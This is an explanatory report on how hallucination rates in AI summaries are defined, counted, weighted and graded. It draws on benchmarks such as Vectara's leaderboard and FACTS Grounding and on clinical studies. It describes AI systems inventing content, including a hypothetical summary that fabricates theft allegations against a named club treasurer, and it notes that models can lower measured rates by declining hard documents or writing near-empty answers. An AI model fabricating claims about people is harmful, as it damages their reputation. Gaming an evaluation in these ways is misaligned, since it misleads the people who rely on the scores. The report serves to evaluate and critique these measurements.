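# Measuring invented content in AI summaries, and what the measurements prove about harm to a named person

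## What counts as invented content and how a rate is formed

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize news articles, medical notes and search results. Some of these summaries contain statements that the original document does not support. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations, and this report calls them invented content. A person or a program can compare each summary with its original document, and the rate is the share of summaries that contain invented content.

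Suppose a local paper reports that Dana Whitlock has stepped down after six years as treasurer of a youth football club, and that the club has asked an accountant to review its books, as it does whenever the post changes hands. A reader asks an AI system to summarise the article, and it responds: "Dana Whitlock has stepped down as treasurer following allegations that she misused club funds. An accountant is reviewing the books." The article mentions no allegations. When Whitlock complains, the system's maker points to a published test in which 2% of its summaries contained invented content.

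The 2% figure is an average over other documents, so it supports only limited conclusions about the sentence on Whitlock. It also depends on choices the testers made before they counted anything, such as whether to count a true but unsupported remark as an error and how to treat cases where the system declines to answer. A worked example below shows how the same ten summaries can yield a rate of 20% or 4%.

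### Contradictions and unsupported additions

The source is the document, or set of documents, that the system is given to summarise. A grounded summary is supposed to contain only what its source supports, and invented content is anything in it that the source contradicts or does not support. If the summary had Whitlock leaving after two years, it would contradict the article's figure of six. The sentence about allegations is invented content because the article does not mention any, even though treasurers do sometimes resign amid allegations and nothing in the article contradicts the claim.

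*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of AI summaries that people checked by hand, calls contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic ones. Some medical researchers use finer grades. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, uses four: strong support, weak support, no support and contradiction. Support is weak when, for instance, a summary mentions diabetes and the record shows long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diabetes diagnosis. Contradiction ranks as the most critical grade because the record itself proves the error. That ordering makes sense for a hospital but would not suit Whitlock, whose complaint is about an unsupported addition.

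The word "hallucination" does not always cover both statements that the source doesn't support and statements that it contradicts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They called a statement a hallucination only if the correct information was absent from the original note, and an inaccuracy if the note contained it. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and inaccuracies in 10%. A summary could contain both, so the share with either kind of invented content is between 42% and 52%. Comparing two published rates requires first converting them to the same definition, and the published figures often allow only a range.

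The source should also be the text the system would receive in practice. In that study, a privacy filter had removed words from the notes, and GPT-4 filled in some of the gaps, for example with "headache". Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues sorted by type, 15 were filled gaps of this kind. A hospital running the same model on unredacted notes would presumably not see them.

### Support and truth

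Whether the source supports a statement and whether the statement is true are separate questions, and the answers combine in four ways.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The summary gives Whitlock six years as treasurer, as the article does, and six is right. | The article misprints nine years as six, and the summary repeats "six". |
| **The source does not support it** | The summary adds that the club plays in the county league, which it does. | The summary adds allegations that nobody has made. |

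A test of grounded summaries checks only whether a summary matches its source. Bao and colleagues give an extreme case in which a passage claims that water has a smell, so a summary that correctly calls water odourless counts as a hallucination. The reverse case matters more to a person in Whitlock's position. If the newspaper had printed a false allegation, a summary repeating it would pass the test, yet it would do her much the same damage as an invented one. A court would care whether the allegation was true, which the test does not check.

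In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries match their source even when the source is false. They changed the meaning of real radiology reports by swapping terms, for example replacing "adenoma", a benign tumour, with "adenocarcinoma", a cancer. Six models then summarised the altered reports for patients. A faithful summary had to include the altered finding, even if it was wrong about the actual patient. GPT-5-mini, which scored best on faithfulness, fully reflected the changes in only about 40% of its summaries and partly reflected them in about another 42%.

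Content that the source doesn't support can still be correct. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the discharge summaries of 200 hospital admissions into single facts and had a language model look for each fact in the notes written earlier in the stay. It found support for only 18.8% of the facts in the doctors' own summaries, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for summaries that two AI models wrote from those notes. Nothing in the study suggests that the doctors made up the unsupported facts. The notes were all the models had, but the doctors had other information. They may have talked to the patient and decided on follow-up care that no earlier note recorded.

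Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition should count against a system. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object that checking against the source alone lumps useful background together with fabrication. They compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five sets of documents. The instructions for four sets forbade adding anything absent from the source, while those for the fifth, science news, invited explanations of technical terms. When checkers used the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average only on science news, and those scores recovered once the checkers consulted outside knowledge.

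However, a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell a true addition from a false one, and checking requires research beyond the source. The tolerant rule is fairer to the writer but takes more work to apply. The instruction given to the system seems to be the best guide to which rule to use. If the system was told to add nothing, every addition is a failure, but if it was invited to add context, a strict count penalises it for following instructions.

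### Why summaries are checkable

With the article supplied, a grader checks whether its few dozen words support the statement. Someone who has never heard of Dana Whitlock can do this, and a second grader can repeat the check on the same text. If the reader had instead asked the system "Who is Dana Whitlock?" with no article attached, the grader would have to find out what is true of her. Finding no allegation would not prove that none exists, since one might be in a court file or an unindexed newspaper.

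The software company Vectara, which runs a widely cited leaderboard of hallucination rates, chose to test summarisation partly because AI search tools rely on a similar skill. Many of these tools fetch documents and then have a model answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Vectara's *Cut the Bull Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* argues that a model's accuracy at summarising gives an estimate of how accurate such a tool will be when the search results are accurate. If the search returns an article about a different Dana Whitlock, or a false one about the right person, a model that summarises accurately can still make false statements about her.

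### FaithBench's four labels

Reasonable people disagree about many cases that fall between a clean summary and an invented allegation. Bao and colleagues asked annotators to mark each doubtful passage in a summary with one of three labels. A summary with no marks counts as consistent.

- **Consistent:** the source reports a train 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary has it two and three-quarter hours late. (This example is made up; the others come from the annotators' guide.)
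- **Benign:** the source gives the price of Tesla's Model S, and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car. The source never quite states this, but common knowledge supports it and few readers would mind.
- **Questionable:** the same late train is now "almost 3 hours" late. Whether that is an error depends on whom you ask.
- **Unwanted:** a person ordered a pizza, and the summary calls it yummy, which is an unsupported addition. Or a person ate the pizza and the summary has them throwing it away, which is a contradiction.

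Two of the guide's other unwanted examples apply directly to summaries about people. In one, the source reports that people believed the Earth was flat, and the summary states that it was flat. In a summary about a person, dropping "believed" or "alleged" in this way turns a report of suspicion into a statement of guilt. In the other, the source gives sizes for goldfish and koi, and the summary assigns the goldfish's weight to the koi. Every detail is in the source, but the summary attaches one to the wrong subject. The same error can attach one person's conviction to someone else in the same article.

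The boundaries between the labels are not very firm. One source counted confirmed cases in China and elsewhere as of 22 February 2020, and a summary called them cases of "the disease". Annotators labelled this unwanted, even though most readers would recognise the Covid-19 pandemic. They labelled another summary benign, although it called *Finding Dory* a film and its source had not used the word. The annotators often disagreed about the two middle labels.

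Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any part of it received. The labels, from best to worst, were consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted. They then reported three rates per model, each counting one more label. GPT-4o's rate was 39% with only unwanted content counted, 52% with questionable content included and 66% with benign content as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 49%, 62% and 84%, and its rank among the ten models fell from fourth to a tie for seventh. Benign was the worst label for about a fifth of its summaries. These rates are far too high to represent ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept passages on which automatic checkers disagreed, and the models date from 2024. But the change in rank shows that the definition alone can change which model looks better.

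The same annotations can also give different rates, depending on how the labels are combined and which summaries are counted. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, reused them to test automatic graders. They gave each summary the worst label that a majority of annotators supported, and excluded the benign and questionable summaries.

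### From labels to a rate

A small hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the counting rule. A tester gives a system twelve documents. It declines two and summarises the other ten, making five claims in each summary, or fifty in all. One summary contains two false additions. Another contains one addition that is true but unsupported by its source. The other eight summaries contain no additions.

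| Rule | By summary | By claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: every unsupported claim counts | 2 of 10 = 20% | 3 of 50 = 6% |
| Tolerant: true additions do not count | 1 of 10 = 10% | 2 of 50 = 4% |
| Strict, with refusals in the denominator | 2 of 12 = 17% | 3 of 50 = 6% |

All of these figures correctly describe the same output, so a maker who prefers a low number can quote 4% and a critic can quote 20%.

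The gap between the rate by summary and the rate by claim widens as summaries get longer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others, the probability that a summary of *k* claims contains at least one invention is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* at 6%, that is 27% for five claims and 71% for twenty. The rate by summary in the example above is 20% rather than 27% because two of the three additions fell in the same summary. Real inventions probably cluster too, so the formula gives a rough estimate and can't replace a direct count.

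*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, puts the published hallucination rates in that field anywhere from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which counted sentences and found a hallucination in 191 of 12,999. The sentences came from 450 notes, about 29 to a note, so the faulty ones could have affected as many as 191 notes, or 42%. If they fell at random, the formula gives about 35%. Williams and colleagues counted by summary and reported 42%. Both studies tested GPT-4. The rates of 1.47% and 42% may well describe systems that invent content about equally often, but the studies used different documents and definitions, so the match is only weak evidence of that.

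Some measures also tolerate a small number of unsupported claims. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports the average share of unsupported claims and the share of notes affected, the latter at two thresholds. Under the strict threshold, a note counts as affected if it contains any unsupported claim. Under the relaxed one, it counts only if less than 95% of its claims have support, so a note with twenty claims can contain one invention and still pass. That is reasonable for most purposes, but if the one invention is an accusation of theft, the relaxed figure leaves out the claim that matters to a complainant.

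A hallucination rate also needs a rule for counting refusals. The answer rate is the share of documents for which the system produced a summary, here 10 of 12, or 83%. Vectara publishes this alongside its hallucination rate, defined as the percentage of articles whose summary scores below 0.5 on HHEM, its own trained classifier. Tamber and colleagues, most of them Vectara researchers, describe the leaderboard's rate as the proportion of generated summaries that contain hallucinations. Taken literally, Vectara's definition would divide by all 12 documents in the worked example and give 17%, while Tamber and colleagues' would divide by the 10 summaries and give 20%. The difference grows with the number of refusals.

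Nobody knows whether the system would have invented content in summaries of the two refused documents. If it had done so in both, the strict rate over all twelve would have been 33%. A system can therefore lower its rate by declining difficult documents. This may be good behaviour, but it shows only in the answer rate. The design of a test can also hide refusals. Vectara's test leaves out articles with objectionable or explicit content because models may refuse to summarise them, as Tamber and colleagues explain, and treats any reply of five words or fewer as a refusal. A longer refusal would go to the classifier as if it were a summary.

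### Weighting by severity

The rates described so far count every invention equally, so a wrong league for the football club counts as much as an allegation of theft. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, raise this problem for AI advice to orthodontists, where an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to act quite differently. Severity weighting is the usual remedy. The grader records how serious each invention is, and the tester either reports the serious ones separately or gives them more weight in the total.

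Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing 25 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, compared every sentence of every note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 were major, which is 44% of the hallucinations and 0.65% of all sentences. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of the transcript sentences, but only 17% of those were major, so a tester who only counted errors would have focused on the type that was less often major. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the rate is more dated than the method. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted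 Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the same major/minor rule at a Japanese hospital and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

The major hallucinations then went through a second step, borrowed from the rules for medical devices, which combines the likelihood of an error with the severity of its consequences. Severity runs from minor to catastrophic and depends partly on how many people suffer, so the death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". Errors that occur less than 1% of the time get the lowest likelihood rating. This is sensible for a health service deciding whether to adopt a tool, but it nearly guarantees a low score for a rare error that harms one person. The severity scale has entries for injury and psychological trauma but none for damage to reputation.

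In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis, instead rated the potential harm of any error from 0 to 5. They reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations, and each point of harm took 0.2 off a score of 1. They found hallucinations in 41 notes, or 11.5%, and rated nine of those 4 or 5. Applying these weights to the published counts gives an average deduction for hallucinations of 0.061 per note, which is a weighted rate of 6.1%, compared with 11.5% unweighted.

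Under this arithmetic, five errors of severity 1 count as much as one of severity 5, which is hard to accept given the doctors' examples. An irrelevant remark about a patient's ability to use a computer got a 1, and a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin got a 5. A false statement that a patient was on methadone, a drug often prescribed for opioid addiction, got a 3. That score may be fair for the medical risk, but the patient might consider the error more serious if an employer read the note.

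An average severity score can also hide a single serious error. Williams and colleagues scored the potential harm of each error in their emergency summaries from 0 to 7. The hallucinations averaged 0.42, but one scored 6. In that summary, GPT-4 had written that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Such an average would hide Whitlock's case too. For a severity score to be useful to her, the testers would need a scale that ranks a false accusation against a named person near the top, and they would have to settle it before they saw the summaries.

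## Choosing the documents to be summarised

The 2% rate in Whitlock's case would have been different if the testers had used different documents. A model that summarises short news stories almost without error may still invent content when it summarises a long technical manual, and the published rate is an average over the mix of documents the testers chose. The testers decide the documents' length, difficulty and subjects, whether to publish them, and what instructions to give the model.

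### Vectara's two document sets

Vectara's leaderboard has used two sets of documents. For the first, which dates from 2023, the company took articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues report that half of the articles had 217 words or fewer and a quarter had 42 or fewer. Vectara gave the models 1,000 documents but calculated the rates from only the 831 that no model's content filter had rejected, according to its results page, *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

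By 2025 the leading models scored so similarly that the set no longer separated them well. In November 2025 Vectara launched a second set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 24,000 words. It classed 3,792 of the articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, politics, finance and sport.

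### Length and difficulty

Vectara sorted the new articles into ten groups by length and found that the hallucination rate generally rose with length. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 AI responses that people checked by hand, had already shown this for news summaries. Summaries of the shortest third of articles contained 0.29 hallucinated passages on average, compared with 0.36 for the middle third and 0.44 for the longest. This may be partly because longer articles get longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

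Difficulty is harder to define. Vectara's example of a low-complexity text is a news article about the writer's own panic attacks. Its high-complexity example comes from the manual for an electronic chip and explains how the settings of 16 pins control the device's startup. Models consistently invented content more often when summarising the complex texts.

Difficult texts are useful for telling good models apart, but they also raise the average. Suppose a model invents content in 5% of its summaries of easy texts and 15% of its summaries of hard ones. If *w* is the share of easy texts in the test, the overall rate is

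*w* × 5% + (1 − *w*) × 15%.

An even mix of easy and hard texts, like Vectara's, gives a rate of 10%. If nine texts in ten are easy, the same model gets 6%. A company whose customers mostly summarise short emails could fairly argue that 6% describes its product better, if the tester had published separate rates for easy and hard texts. For Whitlock, whose article was a short local news story, the 5% rate for easy texts is more relevant than either average.

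### Public or secret texts

Vectara published the articles in its first set alongside the models' summaries, so any developer could have trained a model on them. Researchers use the term contamination for training on test material. A model trained on a test's articles, perhaps together with good summaries of them, may do better on the test than it would on new articles. Contamination could also raise the measured rate of invention, because a model may add true details about a news event that were in its training data but not in the article, and a strict grader would count those as inventions.

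Niu and colleagues used both older articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and recent ones from a news platform. The six models they tested, all from 2023, hallucinated in 30.9% of summaries of the older articles and 27.6% of summaries of the recent ones. The models showed no sign of doing better on articles that might have been in their training data, but the recent articles were also shorter, which could have hidden such an effect.

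Vectara keeps its second set of articles secret. This makes it harder to train models on them, but outsiders have to rely on the company's description of what the set contains. Whitlock could not find out, for example, how many of the articles are about private individuals.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models stick to a supplied document, using 860 published examples and another 859 kept private. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained it on that half, but the first results suggest that a gap can have other causes. Averaged over three graders, GPT-4o scored 78.2% on the public half and 79.4% on the private half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% and 70.9%. Haiku came out before the public half did, so training on the test can't explain its gap. The two halves may have differed in ways that affected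 Haiku's scores.

The documents in both halves came from the internet, so models may well have trained on them even if they never saw the test questions. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the questions were new, that ordinary training does not teach a model to rely only on a supplied document, and that all leading models have trained on similar web data. The last point supports ranking the models, because contamination would affect them all in roughly the same way. It gives less support to an absolute rate of invented content, which could still be too low for documents that no model has seen, such as a new article in a local paper.

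### Instructions to the model

Vectara's original prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passage and to summarise its core information concisely. The stricter new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, requires the model to keep the passage's tone, and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. It also supplies a sentence for the model to use if it cannot summarise the text.

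The ban on inference should reduce inventions, at least in models that follow it. The length limit probably has different effects on short and long articles. An article of 217 words, the median length in the old set, could have a summary of only 43 words. Most models wrote between 60 and 120 words on average under the old prompt, so they would have had to make fewer claims under the new one. An article of 24,000 words could have a summary of up to 4,800 words, which could contain far more errors.

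Supplying the sentence "I am unable to summarize this text" makes it easier for a model to decline. Vectara would have missed this seven-word refusal under its old five-word limit for spotting refusals, so it has presumably changed that limit as well. The new hallucination rate covers only the articles that the model summarised. Vectara's launch chart of the best 25 models left out any that had summarised less than 95% of the articles, but a model that just met that threshold could still have skipped about 387 of them.

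An ordinary user's instructions may be much looser than either prompt. Whitlock's reader asked only for a summary of the article and did not tell the system to avoid inference. A rate measured with a strict prompt may therefore be too low for Whitlock's case, unless the product adds similar instructions.

### How much of the rise came from the documents

The rates at the launch of the new set were much higher than those in Vectara's last table for the old set. All of these models have since had successors.

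| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (the lowest) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for a later version | above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed (Claude Sonnet 4 had 4.5%) | above 10% |
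| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed (a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.6%) | 13.6% |

The increase varied widely between models. Flash-Lite's rate barely changed, and by less than the margin of error for a test of 831 articles. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at least quadrupled. The two models were too close to separate on the old set, so a buyer relying on those results would have had no warning that Flash-Lite would be clearly better on the new one.

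Vectara attributes the higher rates to the new documents, which are longer and more challenging. The documents probably explain much of the difference, since rates within the new set rise with length and complexity. But Vectara changed the prompt at the same time, and it may also have changed the grader, a trained classifier called HHEM. The August 2025 table used HHEM-2.1. The launch announcement mentions only a commercial version, without a number. DEV.co, an outside site that describes the leaderboard as of May 2026, lists HHEM-2.3. The grader had apparently changed by then, but it is unclear whether it changed at the launch.

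The published figures therefore can't show how much of the rise came from the documents. To find out, Vectara could run the same models on both sets with the same prompt and the same version of HHEM. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the second version of FACTS Grounding, by contrast, kept all the prompts and documents and replaced only the models that do the grading. If the same model's answers get a different score under the new version, the difference comes from the graders.

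### What other fixed sets contain

Niu and colleagues gave models three kinds of task: summarising news, answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, and writing an overview of a restaurant or bar from a database record and a few customer reviews. Across the six models, 43.1% of responses contained a hallucination. That figure depends heavily on the restaurant task, where the rate was 68.6%, compared with 29.8% for the news summaries. GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.9% of its answers, 7.8% of its news summaries and 28.1% of its restaurant overviews.

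Some of the restaurant errors came from blank fields. If the takeaway field was blank, for example, a model might write that the restaurant did not offer takeaway food. That error is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but the same kind of error could matter a great deal in summaries of records about people. A blank next to "licence valid" might become a statement that someone has no licence.

Vectara's old table listed a rate of 1.8% for GPT-4, less than a quarter of the 7.8% that Niu and colleagues found for news summaries. Both tests drew many of their articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the subject matter can't explain much of the difference. But Niu and colleagues used longer articles and a different prompt, and they had people grade the summaries, whereas Vectara used a classifier.

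TofuEval, which Tamber and colleagues used to test graders, contains summaries of dialogue that focus on a particular topic, and some of the dialogue comes from meeting records. These meeting summaries are closer than news summaries to what a system produces when someone asks what a meeting decided about Dana Whitlock. The model has to find the relevant remarks and keep track of who made them, and it may attribute one speaker's words to another. An error rate measured on news articles gives little information about that kind of mistake.

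The requests in FACTS Grounding are more varied and include questions, summaries and rewriting. Its documents average 2,500 tokens and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that required expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the test probably understates the error rate for specialist work.

A model can score well on a test that only counts errors by writing almost nothing. FACTS Grounding addresses this by counting a response as inaccurate if all three grading models agree that it fails to address the request. One of the paper's examples is a reply to a request for the main reasons a company's revenue had fallen: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Nothing in it is invented, but it is useless. The rule lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Vectara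 reports the average length of each model's summaries, which hints at the same problem, but it has no comparable rule.

### Studies of products in use

In all of these tests, the tester chooses the document given to the model. An AI search tool finds its own documents, and its users ask whatever they like. Researchers who study such a tool have less control, but they see the errors that its users encounter.

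*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers submitted 55,393 trending queries, of which 7,583 produced an overview. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

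The results look worse when counted by overview, since 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. With about 13 claims per overview, the formula from the previous section would predict 78% if errors were independent, so the errors evidently cluster in some overviews.

Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim that only a YouTube video supported would count as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in overviews that cited such sites were supported, the rate of doubtful claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, so more than half of the claims in the climate category appeared wrong. A person who wants to complain about an overview should save the cited pages as well as the overview, because the pages may soon change.

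*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical topics, leaves a statement out of its rate if the readable cited pages do not support it and another cited page is unavailable. This avoids blaming Google for pages that the researchers could not read. The study also reports statements without any citation separately. With both groups excluded, the rate covers only 12,175 of 24,060 statements, about half of what users saw.

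Oumi, a company that develops software for detecting hallucinations, found a much higher figure for the same product. Early in 2026, it reported that cited sources did not support 33% of the claims in AI Overviews. Its queries came from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending queries. Oumi also compared each claim only with the passages that Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on the page. A claim supported by the third paragraph of a page would therefore fail Oumi's test if Google had linked only to the first. The two studies also used different graders, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

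Oumi did the test for the New York Times. In the newspaper's report, which the Miami Herald ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a Google spokesperson objected that the questions did not reflect what people search for. That is a fair criticism of the 33% as an estimate for ordinary use, but it applies less to the comparison between Google's older and newer models, because Oumi ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025 and February 2026. The share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%, but among those correct overviews, the share with claims that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

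Neither study covers many people like Whitlock, a former club treasurer whose name would almost certainly never trend. Trending queries tend to concern celebrities, sports and major news. More than half of the queries in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sport, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to less common searches.

Broadcasters have used journalists as graders instead. In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) answered questions about the news, and found significant problems in 51% of the responses. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, extended the work to 22 organisations in 18 countries. Each organisation put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, and its journalists rated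 the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 responses. Sourcing problems were significant in 31% and accuracy problems in 20%. The choice of questions again made a large difference. With sourcing problems excluded, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. For the BBC alone, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, but the BBC's second round also tested the free versions of the assistants.

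The 45% figure does not measure how often the assistants invented content, because an answer with no sources or too little context counts as having a significant problem even if every statement in it is true. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the journalists who graded the answers worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers. Still, journalists can spot failures that a comparison with the cited page would miss. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer partly on a satirical radio segment, which it presented as a serious source. It also linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A grader with only a transcript of the segment might have passed much of the answer, because the segment contained most of the quoted words.

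### Articles about crime and sex

Vectara left objectionable and explicit articles out of its first set, and lost another 169 documents to content filters, which sometimes reacted to single words in harmless articles. It reasonably counted only the documents that every model had summarised, because if one model summarises a murder trial and another declines, their rates cover different documents.

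However, articles about fraud, violence and sexual abuse are also the most likely to contain accusations against named people. They mention suspects, victims, witnesses and lawyers together, so a summary can easily accuse the wrong person. Leaving out these articles sets their weight to zero in the weighted average above. The published rate would be the same whether the model made such errors in 1% of crime stories or in 30%. The error rate on these articles could be lower than average if developers have trained their models to be careful with accusations, but a test that excludes the articles can't show this.

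The second set includes law and politics, so it may include some of these stories again. Vectara's announcement gives no rule on objectionable content, and outsiders cannot check whether such stories are included because the set is secret. It would be better to keep the articles and publish the answer rate for each subject, so that readers could see where models decline to summarise and how often they make mistakes when they do summarise.

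Including crime stories would still not test for the kind of error made about Whitlock. Her article did not mention a crime, and nothing in it would have triggered a content filter. The model added the allegations itself, perhaps because resignations and reviews of accounts often appear together in stories about fraud. To measure this kind of error, a tester would need many articles that report no wrongdoing but resemble stories about scandals, such as reports of sudden departures, routine audits or people who helped the police as witnesses. The test would also have to be large. If a model invents an accusation in one of every 1,000 such summaries, a test with 300 summaries has a 74% chance of finding no invented accusations. With 3,000, the chance falls to 5%.

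## Grading the summaries

After the system summarises the documents, a grader, which can be a person or a program, decides which summaries contain invented content. People are too slow and expensive for a test like Vectara's, with thousands of articles and dozens of models, so most leaderboard rates come from programs. A program's mistakes can make the rate too high or too low.

A grader can miss invented content or flag a clean summary by mistake. Sensitivity is the share of summaries with invented content that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of clean summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A grader that passes every summary has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

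The Whitlock example shows how each kind of grader works. Suppose the article about her has two sentences, one on her departure as treasurer and one on the review the club orders whenever the post changes hands. The summary also has two sentences, one with the invented allegations and one on the accountant. All scores below for this pair are made up.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To grade a summary, the tester uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis (*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, 2026). These models are usually trained on short texts, so some graders compare the source and the summary sentence by sentence. The Whitlock texts have two sentences each, so there are four pairs to compare.

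| Probability that the source sentence implies the summary sentence | "…following allegations that she misused club funds" | "An accountant is reviewing the books" |
|---|---|---|
| Whitlock has stepped down | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The club has asked for a review | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The grader keeps the best score for each summary sentence, here 0.04 and 0.90, then combines them into one score for the summary. The average is 0.47, which would narrowly fail a threshold of 0.5. But if nine sentences scored 0.90 and only one scored 0.04, the average would be 0.81 and the summary would pass. Using the lowest score instead would catch the accusation in both cases.

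How the grader treats the "neither" outcome also matters. A grader that counted only contradictions would miss the allegations, because the article does not contradict them.

Entailment models are small and need little compute. They give the same scores each time, and a tester can look up which pair caused a failure. They do poorly on facts that span several sentences. "The club reviews its books whenever it changes treasurer" is a fair summary of the article, but neither source sentence supports it alone, because only one of them mentions which post Whitlock held. This problem would show up as false alarms on summaries that combine information well. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* also cites a 2019 finding that standard entailment data transferred poorly to summaries, which led later researchers to train graders on other data.

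### Trained classifiers

HHEM, the grader behind Vectara's leaderboard, developed from this approach. Vectara built the first version by training a small Microsoft language model on entailment data, then on examples that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. HHEM processes the source and the summary together and produces a single score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as an invention.

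In one of Vectara's examples, the source describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down aeroplane. The statement that someone is outdoors on a horse scores 0.996, and the statement that someone is ordering an omelette at a diner scores below 0.001. When the source says that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" scores close to 0, even though both sentences use the same words. When the source says that a man buys a drink in a bar, the statement that a "bloke" "swigs alcohol at a pub" scores 0.61. The threshold counts both 0.61 and 0.996 as passes, although the first is doubtful and the second is nearly certain.

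HHEM might score the Whitlock summary 0.2, and the tester would record an invention. The score doesn't identify the invented content, so someone would still have to read both texts to find it.

Different versions of HHEM can score the same summary very differently. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a source that describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* without naming its director or writers. The summary names Richard Linklater as director and credits the script to Linklater and Vanessa Taylor. HHEM-1.0 gave this summary 0.98, a confident pass, and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

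The first version of HHEM could handle only 512 tokens of source and summary combined, or roughly 380 words. Vectara has since released HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download and run on a desktop computer, and it sells a more advanced version, HHEM-2.3, as an online service. Downloading a fixed version helps anyone who may have to defend a measurement later, because another person can run it on the same summaries and should get the same scores.

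However, the open version misses many inventions. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the open and paid versions on human-labelled data, including news summaries from RAGTruth, the collection by Niu and colleagues. Vectara grouped the news summaries by the length of their source. In each group, the open version caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries, while the paid version caught at least 75.8%. The open version's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.64, which is a passing score. The paid version did worse on shorter meeting transcripts, where it missed 41% of the hallucinated summaries.

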